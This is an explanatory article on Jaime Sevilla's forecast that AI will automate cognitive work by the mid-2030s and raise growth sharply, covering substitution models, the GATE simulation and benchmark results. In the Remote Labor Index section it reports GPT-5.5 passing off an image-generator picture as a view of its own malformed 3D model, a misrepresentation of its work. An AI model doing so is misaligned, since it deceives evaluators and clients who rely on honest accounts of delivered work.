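# Jaime Sevilla on AI, automation and economic growth

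## What Sevilla expects AI to do to the economy by 2040

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effect on the economy. He has a background in mathematics and computer science and is chief executive of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute he co-founded in 2022. The institute collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, tests what models can do, and publishes forecasts. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $10.3 million raised, and named the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those who commission work from it. Henshall (2024) described Sevilla in the *Time* article *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* as a 28-year-old trying to model where the technology is heading.

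Sevilla expects AI to do all thinking work as cheaply as people by about the mid-2030s, raising economic growth to roughly 10% a year. He expects growth to rise much further once robots can do physical work. Many economists expect far less. Sevilla set out the forecast in September 2025 on the podcast *Forecasting AI progress until 2040* with Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends. Most of what follows comes from that conversation.

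### Growth rates and kinds of work

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise, after inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the size of the economy over time. An economy growing at a constant rate g, written as a fraction, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

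| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Place in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | United States in 2025 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 | United States around 2030 |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 | About 2034 or 2035 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Threshold of "explosive" growth |

Explosive growth means growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent world average. Sevilla and Edelman count growth as explosive only if it averages at least 30% a year over five or more consecutive years. Rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for seventy years, so even the 10% in the middle of the forecast would be a sharp break from the past.

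The forecast measures automation by the share of tasks that AI can do. A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing software, require thinking and a computer but no physical action. Physical tasks, such as laying pipes or nursing a patient, also require a body, so AI needs a robot to do them. Most of the forecast's structure comes from the expectation that AI will master cognitive tasks years before there are enough robots to do physical ones.

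### The forecast, period by period

Until about 2030, the main change Sevilla expects is in the scale of AI training. Developers produce a model by running a very large calculation over training data, and the computing power (compute) used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Sevilla and Edelman expect the largest run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ arithmetical operations, a thousand times more than the largest of 2025. They compare this increase with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023, although that increase was closer to ten-thousandfold.

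AI companies' revenues were in the tens of billions of dollars a year and had been tripling annually. Sevilla doubts that tripling can last, but yearly doubling would still bring the total to several hundred billion by 2030, and he argues that this is enough to raise US growth from about 2% to about 4%. But a jump from $300 billion to $600 billion in one year would add about 1% to a US economy of some $30 trillion, only about half of the extra growth. Much of the rest would have to come from building data centres and chip factories, on which Edelman thinks the world could be spending trillions of dollars a year, and from benefits to customers beyond the price they pay.

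Sevilla also offers a rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth in a given year requires AI to take over about 1% of the tasks that people do. Growth stays at the higher rate only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. By this rule, 4% growth requires automating about 2% of tasks a year, and 10% growth requires about 8%. Sevilla estimates that roughly 30% of working time in the United States goes to tasks that need no physical presence. At 8% a year, AI would take over all of these in under four years, which fits his remark that cognitive automation could sustain 10% growth for "a few years". Edelman is less sure of the rule. She accepts that automating everything would bring explosive growth and that the share automated in 2025 was tiny, but she does not know where between those points the large effects begin.

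Sevilla sees two possible paths after 2030. Scaling may slow so much that everything afterward takes a very long time, or automation may raise output, which pays for more compute, which automates more. He forecasts the second path, at a reduced speed. Edelman offers a rough model of the slowdown, in which investors put in about ten times what the field earns in a year, and each further tenfold expansion of the infrastructure takes a year longer to build than the last. They still expect AI to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth to reach 10%, by 2034 in Sevilla's forecast and 2035 in Edelman's. Sevilla is inconsistent about whether the growth figure is for the US or the world, comparing it with present US growth at one point and speaking of worldwide growth in his summary. Both liken the pace to fitting all the technological change between 1995 and 2025 into ten years.

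They expect this period to be rough. Edelman foresees high unemployment, falling pay for skills that AI makes common, and AI as a dominant issue in elections before 2030. She recalls how quickly the US Congress passed a stimulus worth trillions of dollars when Covid put people out of work. The forecast describes where the trends lead without that kind of political response, though both speakers think people will intervene.

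Robots add to the automation from 2035 to the early 2040s. On Sevilla and Edelman's timeline, large-scale robot production starts around 2035, and there are hundreds of millions of robots, perhaps billions, by 2038. In his closing summary, Sevilla expects AI to be able to replace practically all human labour by about 2040. Growth then becomes hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Sevilla gives no growth figure for this stage, where he says "our models break down".

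Sevilla and Edelman both think the pace of change after 2035 depends on three unknowns: how quickly factories can build robots, how much more technology a vastly larger scientific workforce would produce, and how much minds far cleverer than any human would add. Sevilla leans towards scepticism about the last two. He guesses that replacing the whole human population with copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would make progress perhaps twice as fast, and certainly not a hundred times. He also expects some obstacle to interrupt the acceleration eventually, as happened in the twentieth century, when growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up. Edelman regards that pause as a brief exception to ten thousand years of accelerating growth.

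### The method, and why the median is a decade later

Sevilla describes the exercise as extending the trends that Epoch AI has measured further than the institute had dared before. To reach the date of 2034, for example, he starts with the thousandfold larger models of 2030 and supposes that they can write all code and solve open problems in mathematics and physics. They would still lack a long tail of cognitive abilities for which evolution has equipped humans unusually well, such as keeping track of a strategic situation or staying coherent through a long piece of work. He expects these to need more compute, but not another ten-thousandfold increase. He guesses a hundredfold, which is half as many powers of ten, and reckons that a slower build-out could deliver it by 2034. He says he had given the matter "a little bit of thinking", but "not much".

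Sevilla extrapolates from an uncertain trend in training compute. A thousandfold rise between September 2025 and the end of 2030 requires compute to grow about 3.7 times a year. In the same conversation, Edelman argues that the fivefold annual growth had probably already ended, since part of it came from ever longer training runs, and that the underlying rate is 2.5 to 3 times a year. At that rate, compute would rise about 130- to 340-fold over the period. She still agrees to the thousandfold figure because she thinks companies could make up the difference by devoting whole data centres to a single training run. Three weeks later, Sevilla, Edelman and two colleagues published an article explaining why OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. They expected GPT-6 to reverse the dip.

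Later figures are mixed evidence for the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the buildings and equipment behind it between July and September 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. That money covers more than training, so it only loosely indicates the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI has also observed that the two companies were expanding faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, in effect by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years their share will be so large that they can grow only as fast as the total does. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so making the total grow faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. This supports the forecast's assumption of a slowdown, which could come before 2030.

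Sevilla's most important reservation comes near the end of the podcast, where he says that the forecast is his modal story, the single most likely course of events, and that his median, the date with even odds on either side, is substantially later, "potentially a decade". The median is later because he sees more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. He can consider 2034 the most likely single year for the automation of cognitive work and still give it less than an even chance of happening by then, because the remaining probability is spread thinly over the 2040s and beyond. His even-odds date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks therefore falls around the mid-2040s, and by his own account the world will probably not reach 10% growth by 2035. He considers the exact sequence "very, very unlikely", as any long chain of specific guesses must be.

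Edelman expects full cognitive automation in 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. She doubts that her own median lags as far behind as Sevilla's, and she spends more time on the fast scenarios because she thinks they matter more for decisions now. Sevilla and Edelman therefore differ more than their nearly identical headline dates suggest.

### The 2030 markers in December 2026

Two of the forecast's predictions about capability can already be checked. Sevilla's "bold prediction" was that by the end of the decade AI would have done most of the work in solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians steering it. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, though he added that it might not be that specific problem. Edelman said she would not be very surprised to see it solved within five years. Fifteen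 months after the podcast, in papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

The other marker is how much code AI writes. Sevilla expected AI to write most code by 2030, with software engineers still reviewing it. Edelman thought engineers would also stop reviewing it once they found that the AI was nearly always right. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the prediction was easiest to meet there because those companies are the most likely early adopters.

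Both results came early, which is some reason to expect cognitive automation earlier than the mid-2040s, but they are much weaker evidence about growth. Sevilla and Edelman had predicted that AI would master mathematics and programming first, because a computer can check the answers and one mind can get far without dealing with the outside world. The date of 2034 depends on the long tail of other tasks. The jump to 10% growth depends on how much of the economy those tasks make up and how much output rises when AI takes them over, and a result in topology is not evidence about either.

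Revenue is a closer test of the economic claim. The *AI Futures Model*, a December 2025 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used Epoch AI data to estimate that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, twice the rate that Sevilla's path to 2030 requires. But AI revenue can grow quickly while national output barely changes, if customers are mostly redirecting money they would have spent on something else.

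Sevilla has not published a revised growth forecast since. At the start of December 2026, his page at Epoch AI listed later work on training models across scattered data centres, on whether AI companies can turn a profit, and, from May 2026, on a possible shortage of computing capacity, with demand for AI output growing much faster than supply. Such a shortage would hold back automation even where models are good enough for the work. Epoch AI as a whole is more guarded than Sevilla, its chief executive. Its overview, *Economic impact of AI*, finds strong arguments that the effects will be transformative and calls their nature and timing "still uncertain".

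### Whether fast automation is desirable

In spring 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Their departure brought into the open the question of whether rapid automation is desirable, as well as likely. Mechanize announced that its goal was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible, and put the potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the amount the world's workers earn. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the reaction for *Fortune*. Some of the sharpest critics were people worried about AI safety who had regarded Epoch AI as an ally.

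Sevilla responded on the institute's behalf in June, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on work that happens to speed up or slow down AI, as long as the main purpose is public understanding. He treated the departures as natural and noted that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

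In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Sevilla as having said some months earlier, "I personally take AI risks seriously". Mowshowitz, a critic of the new company, took Sevilla's wider remarks to mean that he cares about safety, worries mainly that AI will concentrate power in few hands, and has substantial motivation to speed up AI development.

In an interview that thezvi discusses, Mechanize co-founders Besiroglu and Ege Erdil predicted that sometime between 2040 and 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. That is close to Sevilla's median date and well after his modal date. They also shared many of his economic views. A month before the announcement, they and the third named founder, Matthew Barnett, had published GATE, a model of how automation contributes to economic growth, with Sevilla and five others.

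## From automated remote work to faster growth

How much AI can raise growth without robots depends first on how much work can be done without being physically present. Sevilla estimates that such work takes up about 30% of US working time. In an early 2025 article for Epoch AI, Mechanize's Matthew Barnett reached a similar figure and estimated how much larger the economy would become if AI did all of that work.

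### The size of the target

Barnett used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. The model labelled 34% of the tasks as remote. Most jobs combined remote and non-remote tasks, and the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. This suggests that AI without robots could take over part of many jobs but could fully automate relatively few.

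The best-known earlier estimate, by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, was that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Barnett says his own figure of 34% is lower because they made their estimate for the pandemic, when customers accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person. Dingel and Neiman also found that these jobs earn about 46% of all wages. Barnett's figure counts every task equally, so it probably understates the value of remote work.

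### How easily remote work replaces other work

If AI makes remote work almost free, output might rise sharply, or it might stall for lack of in-person workers such as nurses and builders. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Barnett illustrates both cases with examples from economic history. In the first, where s is above 1, power looms made cloth cheap, people bought far more of it, and textiles became a key part of the British economy. In the second, where s is below 1, machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, and farming shrank to 1–2% of US output.

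He combined remote work R and other work N in a standard formula for total output Y:

Y = A [αR^r + (1 − α)N^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

A stands for the level of technology and α for the weight of remote work, which he set at 34%. To estimate s, he used the pandemic as a natural experiment. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Barnett reasoned that GDP should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave him s = 12.9, a number he advises taking "with a huge grain of salt".

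He therefore turned to published estimates of how well skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, or perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low values. He used 0.5 as a pessimistic bound. Economists often use that value for substitution between food and all other goods.

Barnett then multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and assumed that about half of the people displaced by AI would find other work. With s at 0.5, the economy roughly doubles, which is over 7% growth a year if it takes a decade. With s at 10, it grows more than tenfold, or over 25% a year. He thinks the higher figure is more likely. "More than tenfold" understates the formula's result at s = 10, which is about thirtyfold for a hundred times as much remote work and about three-hundredfold for a thousand times as much. Increases this large are a reason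 to doubt that s would stay at 10.

A critic made this point in a published reply to Barnett, arguing that an elasticity describes small changes around the present economy and may not hold for a thousandfold change. The critic's example is an economy with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Customers switch easily between the firms' products, but each firm needs some on-site work that remote work can hardly replace. At first the economy adapts well, because customers buy more of whatever has become cheap. As remote work gets cheaper still, both firms spend nearly all their money on on-site work, and output stops rising. In one version, s starts above 10 and output still levels off at about 2.3 times its original size.

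The critic also doubted the pandemic estimate. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so we can't infer much from their success about jobs like bricklaying, and government stimulus was supporting output at the time. Barnett had anticipated part of this, writing that if the switch was painless because so many tasks were remote all along, then AI could automate more than 34% of tasks. That is a fair point about the scope for automation, but it doesn't support a high elasticity. The pandemic is weak evidence for the tenfold scenario, and the doubling is the safer of Barnett's two results. Even an elasticity of 0.5 may not be a lower bound, since some studies of how industries buy from one another find values close to zero.

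### Where the ceiling comes from

When s is below 1, the ceiling follows from a short calculation. Picture an economy of many equally important tasks with its workers spread evenly across them, and set both the labour in each task and total labour input to 1. AI now supplies unlimited labour to a share f of the tasks. Because r is negative, an unlimited quantity raised to the power r is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − f) units of labour. Total labour input becomes

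[(1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^r]^(1/r) = (1 − f)^(1/r − 1)

and no amount of extra AI can push it higher. *GATE* (2025), the model Sevilla co-wrote, combines tasks with the same formula.

If f = 0.34 and r = −0.65 (an elasticity of about 0.6, slightly above Barnett's pessimistic value), the ceiling is 0.66^(−2.54), or about 2.9 times the original labour input. If machines, buildings and other capital keep pace, output also rises 2.9-fold, or about 11% a year over ten years. If capital stays fixed and has a 35% share of income, output rises by a factor of 2.9^0.65, which is almost exactly 2, or 7% a year over the same period.

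| Elasticity s | Ceiling on labour input, f = 0.34 | Growth a year over ten years, capital keeps pace | Growth a year over ten years, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 9% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 times | 11% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 23% | 14% |
| 1 or more | none | no limit | no limit |

When s exceeds 1, r is positive and there is no ceiling, because the automated tasks stay in the sum and their contribution grows for as long as AI labour does. The result is very sensitive to s just below 1, a range in which the value of s cannot be settled from the evidence. It also depends on f, the weight of remote work. If f were 46%, the share of wages that Dingel and Neiman found, the ceiling at s = 0.6 would be nearly 5 times instead of 2.9.

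All these growth rates are temporary. Once the economy nears its ceiling, more AI of the same kind adds almost nothing, and further growth has to come from automating new tasks or from better technology.

### Sevilla's rule of thumb

Sevilla's own rule is that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, a more cautious estimate than most in the table. It matches the formula when s is zero, meaning that AI contributes only by freeing people for other work. Freeing 1% of the workforce gives the remaining tasks about 1% more labour.

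The rule does not easily produce Sevilla's forecast that growth might rise "up to 10%". He says in the conversation that remote tasks could add 30% to output if AI took them over gradually across a decade. By the rule, automating 30% of tasks over a decade adds three percentage points a year, which would lift US growth from 2% to about 5%. To reach 10%, either AI would have to automate those tasks much faster, or each task would have to add nearly three times as much to output as the rule implies.

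The stronger effect is possible. At s = 0.6, unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks multiplies total labour input by about 2.5, which would produce growth of 9.5% a year over a decade if capital keeps pace. But this assumes that every displaced worker moves to a task AI cannot do. If none of them did, labour input would be multiplied by only 1.7, and growth from this source would be under 6% a year. Sevilla and Edelman expect high unemployment in the same years, so the 10% forecast should probably account for some of that loss.

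### Why going further takes robots

Sevilla does not think automating remote work alone could bring growth to 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. About 70% of working time would still go to tasks that need a body. He expects the software for robots to arrive with the rest of cognitive automation. He thinks the difficulty will be building the machines, because matching the productive capacity of billions of people would take something like billions of robots.

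Edelman's impression was that a humanoid robot, still worse than a person at most things, cost between $100,000 and $1 million in 2025. At $100,000 each, $100 billion buys a million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million. Because $10 trillion is about a third of annual US output, Edelman imagines investors spending $100 billion first, seeing that it is profitable, then spending $1 trillion and then $10 trillion. Sevilla and Edelman estimate that the whole expansion would take about three years. It might go faster if robots can help build robots, which Edelman thinks could begin with as few as 100,000 robots.

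The conversation illustrates how hard such an expansion is by comparing it with world car production, which it puts at about 100,000 a year. The world actually makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so 100,000 is less than half a day's production. Making 100,000 robots a year would therefore be a small job by the car industry's standards, and the world already makes nearly 100 million complicated machines a year. But the car industry took a century to reach that size, and the robot numbers in the forecast for 2038 would require an industry at least as big as today's car industry, built almost at once.

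Edelman doubts that robots will delay faster growth for so long, partly because people can stand in for them. An AI watching through a phone camera could show untrained workers what to do with their hands and point out mistakes, which would let far more people do manual work that now requires skill. Sevilla agrees but thinks the effect would be small. He guesses that moving workers around in this way could raise robot production by only 50%, because the new workers would still be sharing the same number of machines.

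They also disagree about how much AI can speed up robot design. Edelman expects AI to find cheaper robots by running huge numbers of experiments in parallel, and guesses that running a million at once might be equivalent to working through successive designs six or seven times faster. Sevilla thinks improvement mostly comes from building a version, watching people use it and fixing what goes wrong, which takes time however many designers there are.

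Evidence from 2026 supports Sevilla's view of where the difficulty lies, but makes his three-year timeline seem too short. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. For Sevilla's forecast to hold, prices would have to fall many times faster than they have so far, through mass production or the kind of AI-led design that Edelman describes. Sevilla is sceptical of AI-led design, so his timeline relies heavily on mass production.

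### How many digital workers the chips could run

The ceiling calculation assumes unlimited AI labour, and Barnett's scenarios need tens of billions of digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of running AI needed to do as much of a task as one person. A month after the podcast, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

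To estimate how many AI workers OpenAI could run, Denain and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion a day. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by that figure gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. In software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods to get 7 million.

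The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and AI does them cheaply. An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer, while the same work cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5. But the world's workforce is several hundred times larger than the estimated 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI's article concludes that this many digital workers could not drive explosive growth even if they could do everything a person can.

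Supply has grown quickly since. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run one large open model. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The low figure applies when the model has to work with a very long text, as in extended pieces of work, and the high figure applies to short requests. At GPT-5's rate in the METR tests, the low figure is equivalent to roughly 5 million to 50 million digital workers, and the high figure to between 200 million and 2 billion. The conversion is crude because another model may need more or fewer tokens for the same work.

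Emberson and Sevilla found that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. At that pace, it would grow 450-fold in five years, enough to turn 50 million digital workers into more than 20 billion by the end of 2030. The hardware for Barnett's scenarios could therefore exist in the early 2030s, unless growth slows before then, as Sevilla thinks it may. Demand for tokens was growing faster, about tenfold a year, so the price of using the largest models may rise in the meantime.

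In a separate estimate published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and one agent may do more or less than one person's work. The figure of 171 million is roughly the size of the US workforce. At least for the next few years, AI's contribution is therefore likely to be limited more by how much of people's work it can do well than by how many agents can run.

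### How much remote work AI does now

The most direct measurement uses real freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents jobs that clients had paid professionals to do, including architectural drawings, animation, data analysis and web applications. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent did at least as well.

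The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, and their failures followed no simple pattern. They could finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music.

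Sevilla's forecast requires AI to match people on cost as well as quality. The average project in the index paid $600. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per attempt, so if it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking which results were acceptable. The checking expense matters because AI is a poor judge of this work. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own malformed 3D model. An evaluator could discover the substitution only by opening the file.

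The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year on Epoch AI's tests, so the price disadvantage may not last long. The quality of AI work is also improving quickly. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, had AI attempt a set of his tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the trial to employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when staff graded them against the standard they expect of one another.

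Three weeks later Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities. One would expect such a gap between test scores and ordinary work if AI will still lack a long tail of abilities into the 2030s, as Sevilla thinks. A report that falls short of the standard can still save an employee hours, but the task remains a bottleneck as long as someone has to find and fix the report's faults.

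Many people already hand work to AI on those terms. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. This is a share of people, so someone who hands over one small task a month counts as much as someone who hands over half their work. Sevilla's rule of thumb uses the share of all tasks that AI takes over in a year, which could still be very small.

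## How the GATE model turns computing power into growth

Human labour grows slowly, and investment does little to speed it up, whereas an economy that produces more can build more machines and buildings. Much of the case for explosive growth rests on the idea that AI would let labour grow through investment too, since a company can add digital workers by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, before they founded Mechanize.

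The argument depends on diminishing returns. If a fixed number of workers receive more and more machines, each extra machine adds less, until new investment barely covers wear and tear. If savings can buy workers as well as machines, both can double together, and output doubles with them. Erdil and Besiroglu turned this into a condition on price. In one of their models, with no technological progress at all, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than

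$150,000 × v^(10/7)

where v is the share of output that people save and invest. They priced a digital worker at about $15,000, the cost of enough chips and electricity to match a human brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, explosive growth requires an investment rate of 20%, which many countries already reach. But some estimates for the brain are ten times higher. A digital worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices would ease the condition, and the cost of robots, which the calculation leaves out, would tighten it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

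*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, builds the same idea into a simulation of the world economy. Erdil started the project, and Sevilla worked on the engineering and the writing.

### One dollar through the loop

The simulation begins in 2025 with a world economy of about $110 trillion a year. An imagined planner divides all output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, chips, and research on better chips or software. The planner chooses the split that maximizes the value of an average household's lifetime consumption. Consumption counts for about 5% less with each year of delay, and extra consumption counts for less the richer the household is.

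A dollar spent on chips at 2024 prices adds enough hardware for about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Buying chips quickly costs more, because a new chip factory takes around two years to build. On the default settings, expanding the world's stock of chips at a rate of 100% a year costs ten times as much per chip as expanding it very slowly. About 30% of the stock also fails or becomes obsolete each year.

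Research in GATE can improve chips or software. Better chips help only with future purchases, while better software makes every existing chip more productive. GATE combines the amount of hardware and the efficiency of the software into "effective compute", so halving the calculation a method needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Software efficiency initially grows 70% a year. Doubling the research budget speeds this up by only about 10%, and each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 20% slower.

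The planner then divides the effective compute between training AI models and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running determines how many digital workers do them. A digital worker needs at least 10¹⁵ operations a year for the simplest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At 2024 prices, that takes a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the simplest tasks and $1 million's worth for the hardest. Digital workers add to the human workforce, which raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the increase.

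### How much compute automates how many tasks

The step from training to automation is the most speculative part of the loop. Under GATE's default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them at 10^36.5 units of effective compute. The second figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report estimated the requirement from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can set this threshold anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a hundred-millionfold range.

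The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 11 powers of ten less than full automation requires. A setting called the gap fraction sets the share of that distance over which tasks become automatable. At the default of 0.55, no new tasks become automatable until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6. From there, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, and AI can do 55% of tasks at 10^33.5.

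Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training, for example by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In GATE, using a hundred times as much computation on a task is equivalent to a training run ten times larger, up to a limit of about 300 times larger. Sevilla forecasts a training run of about 10³¹ operations in 2034. With the full 300-fold boost, that run would be enough for full automation if software had become a thousand times more efficient since 2025. GATE's compute requirement is therefore roughly in line with his expectations. Rapid growth arrives years earlier in GATE than he expects, mainly because the model's planner spends much more.

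### Growth in the simulations

With the default settings, world output Y is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and A is the level of technology, which stays constant. T is total labour input, human and digital, and combines tasks through the same bottleneck formula as before, with r = −0.65. An optional extra term can represent land or natural resources, which nobody can build more of.

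Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the simulations can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a figure they consider "extremely unlikely" to be right.

The finding of 20% growth at 30% automation depends on how quickly automation happens, and therefore on how much the planner invests. In a short calculation that assumes plentiful AI labour, going from 10% to 30% automation multiplies total labour input by about 1.9, which raises output about 1.5-fold if ordinary capital is unchanged. That is 23% growth a year if spread over two years, but only about 4% if spread over ten.

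GATE has three options that make the simulations less extreme. The first has the planner underestimate the benefits of research, because a company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave even odds that it would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. The third prevents workers from changing tasks, so people whose work AI takes over cannot help relieve bottlenecks elsewhere. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. It becomes explosive around full automation.

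Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks and these frictions to matter more, and they became more confident that AI could greatly speed up growth. But GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Full automation turns out to be possible even when the planner is uncertain. The options therefore test how much friction can slow automation, but are little help in judging whether it might stall permanently.

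### The investment test

Most of GATE's results are about future years, but its investment figure for 2025 can already be checked against actual spending. In the simulation, the best amount to invest in AI that year is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world saves only about 27% of its output, so AI would have taken nearly all of those savings.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). These totals exclude other investors but include some spending unrelated to AI. GATE's simulated figure for 2025 is about 60 times what the four companies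 spent that year and more than 30 times what they planned to spend in 2026.

The planner spends so much because automating work would be so valuable. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could do all of their work, having it six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion. Sevilla and colleagues worked through an example of this reasoning in 2024, which Potlogea and Ho cite to support their own argument.

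They offer several explanations for the gap. AI companies may expect to capture only a small part of the benefits, or may fear regulation and punitive taxes. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. Investors may also avoid risks they cannot quantify, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow one another. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. The first explanation accounts for little of the gap in the model, because having the planner underestimate the benefits of research barely changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers that investment to about 15% of world output, which is still about $16 trillion.

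Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause of the gap, but they take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is stronger evidence that the model's planner is unrealistic, because in the default simulation the planner knows from the start that full automation is possible and how much compute it will take. Real investors don't know either of these things, and those who invest too early could lose everything.

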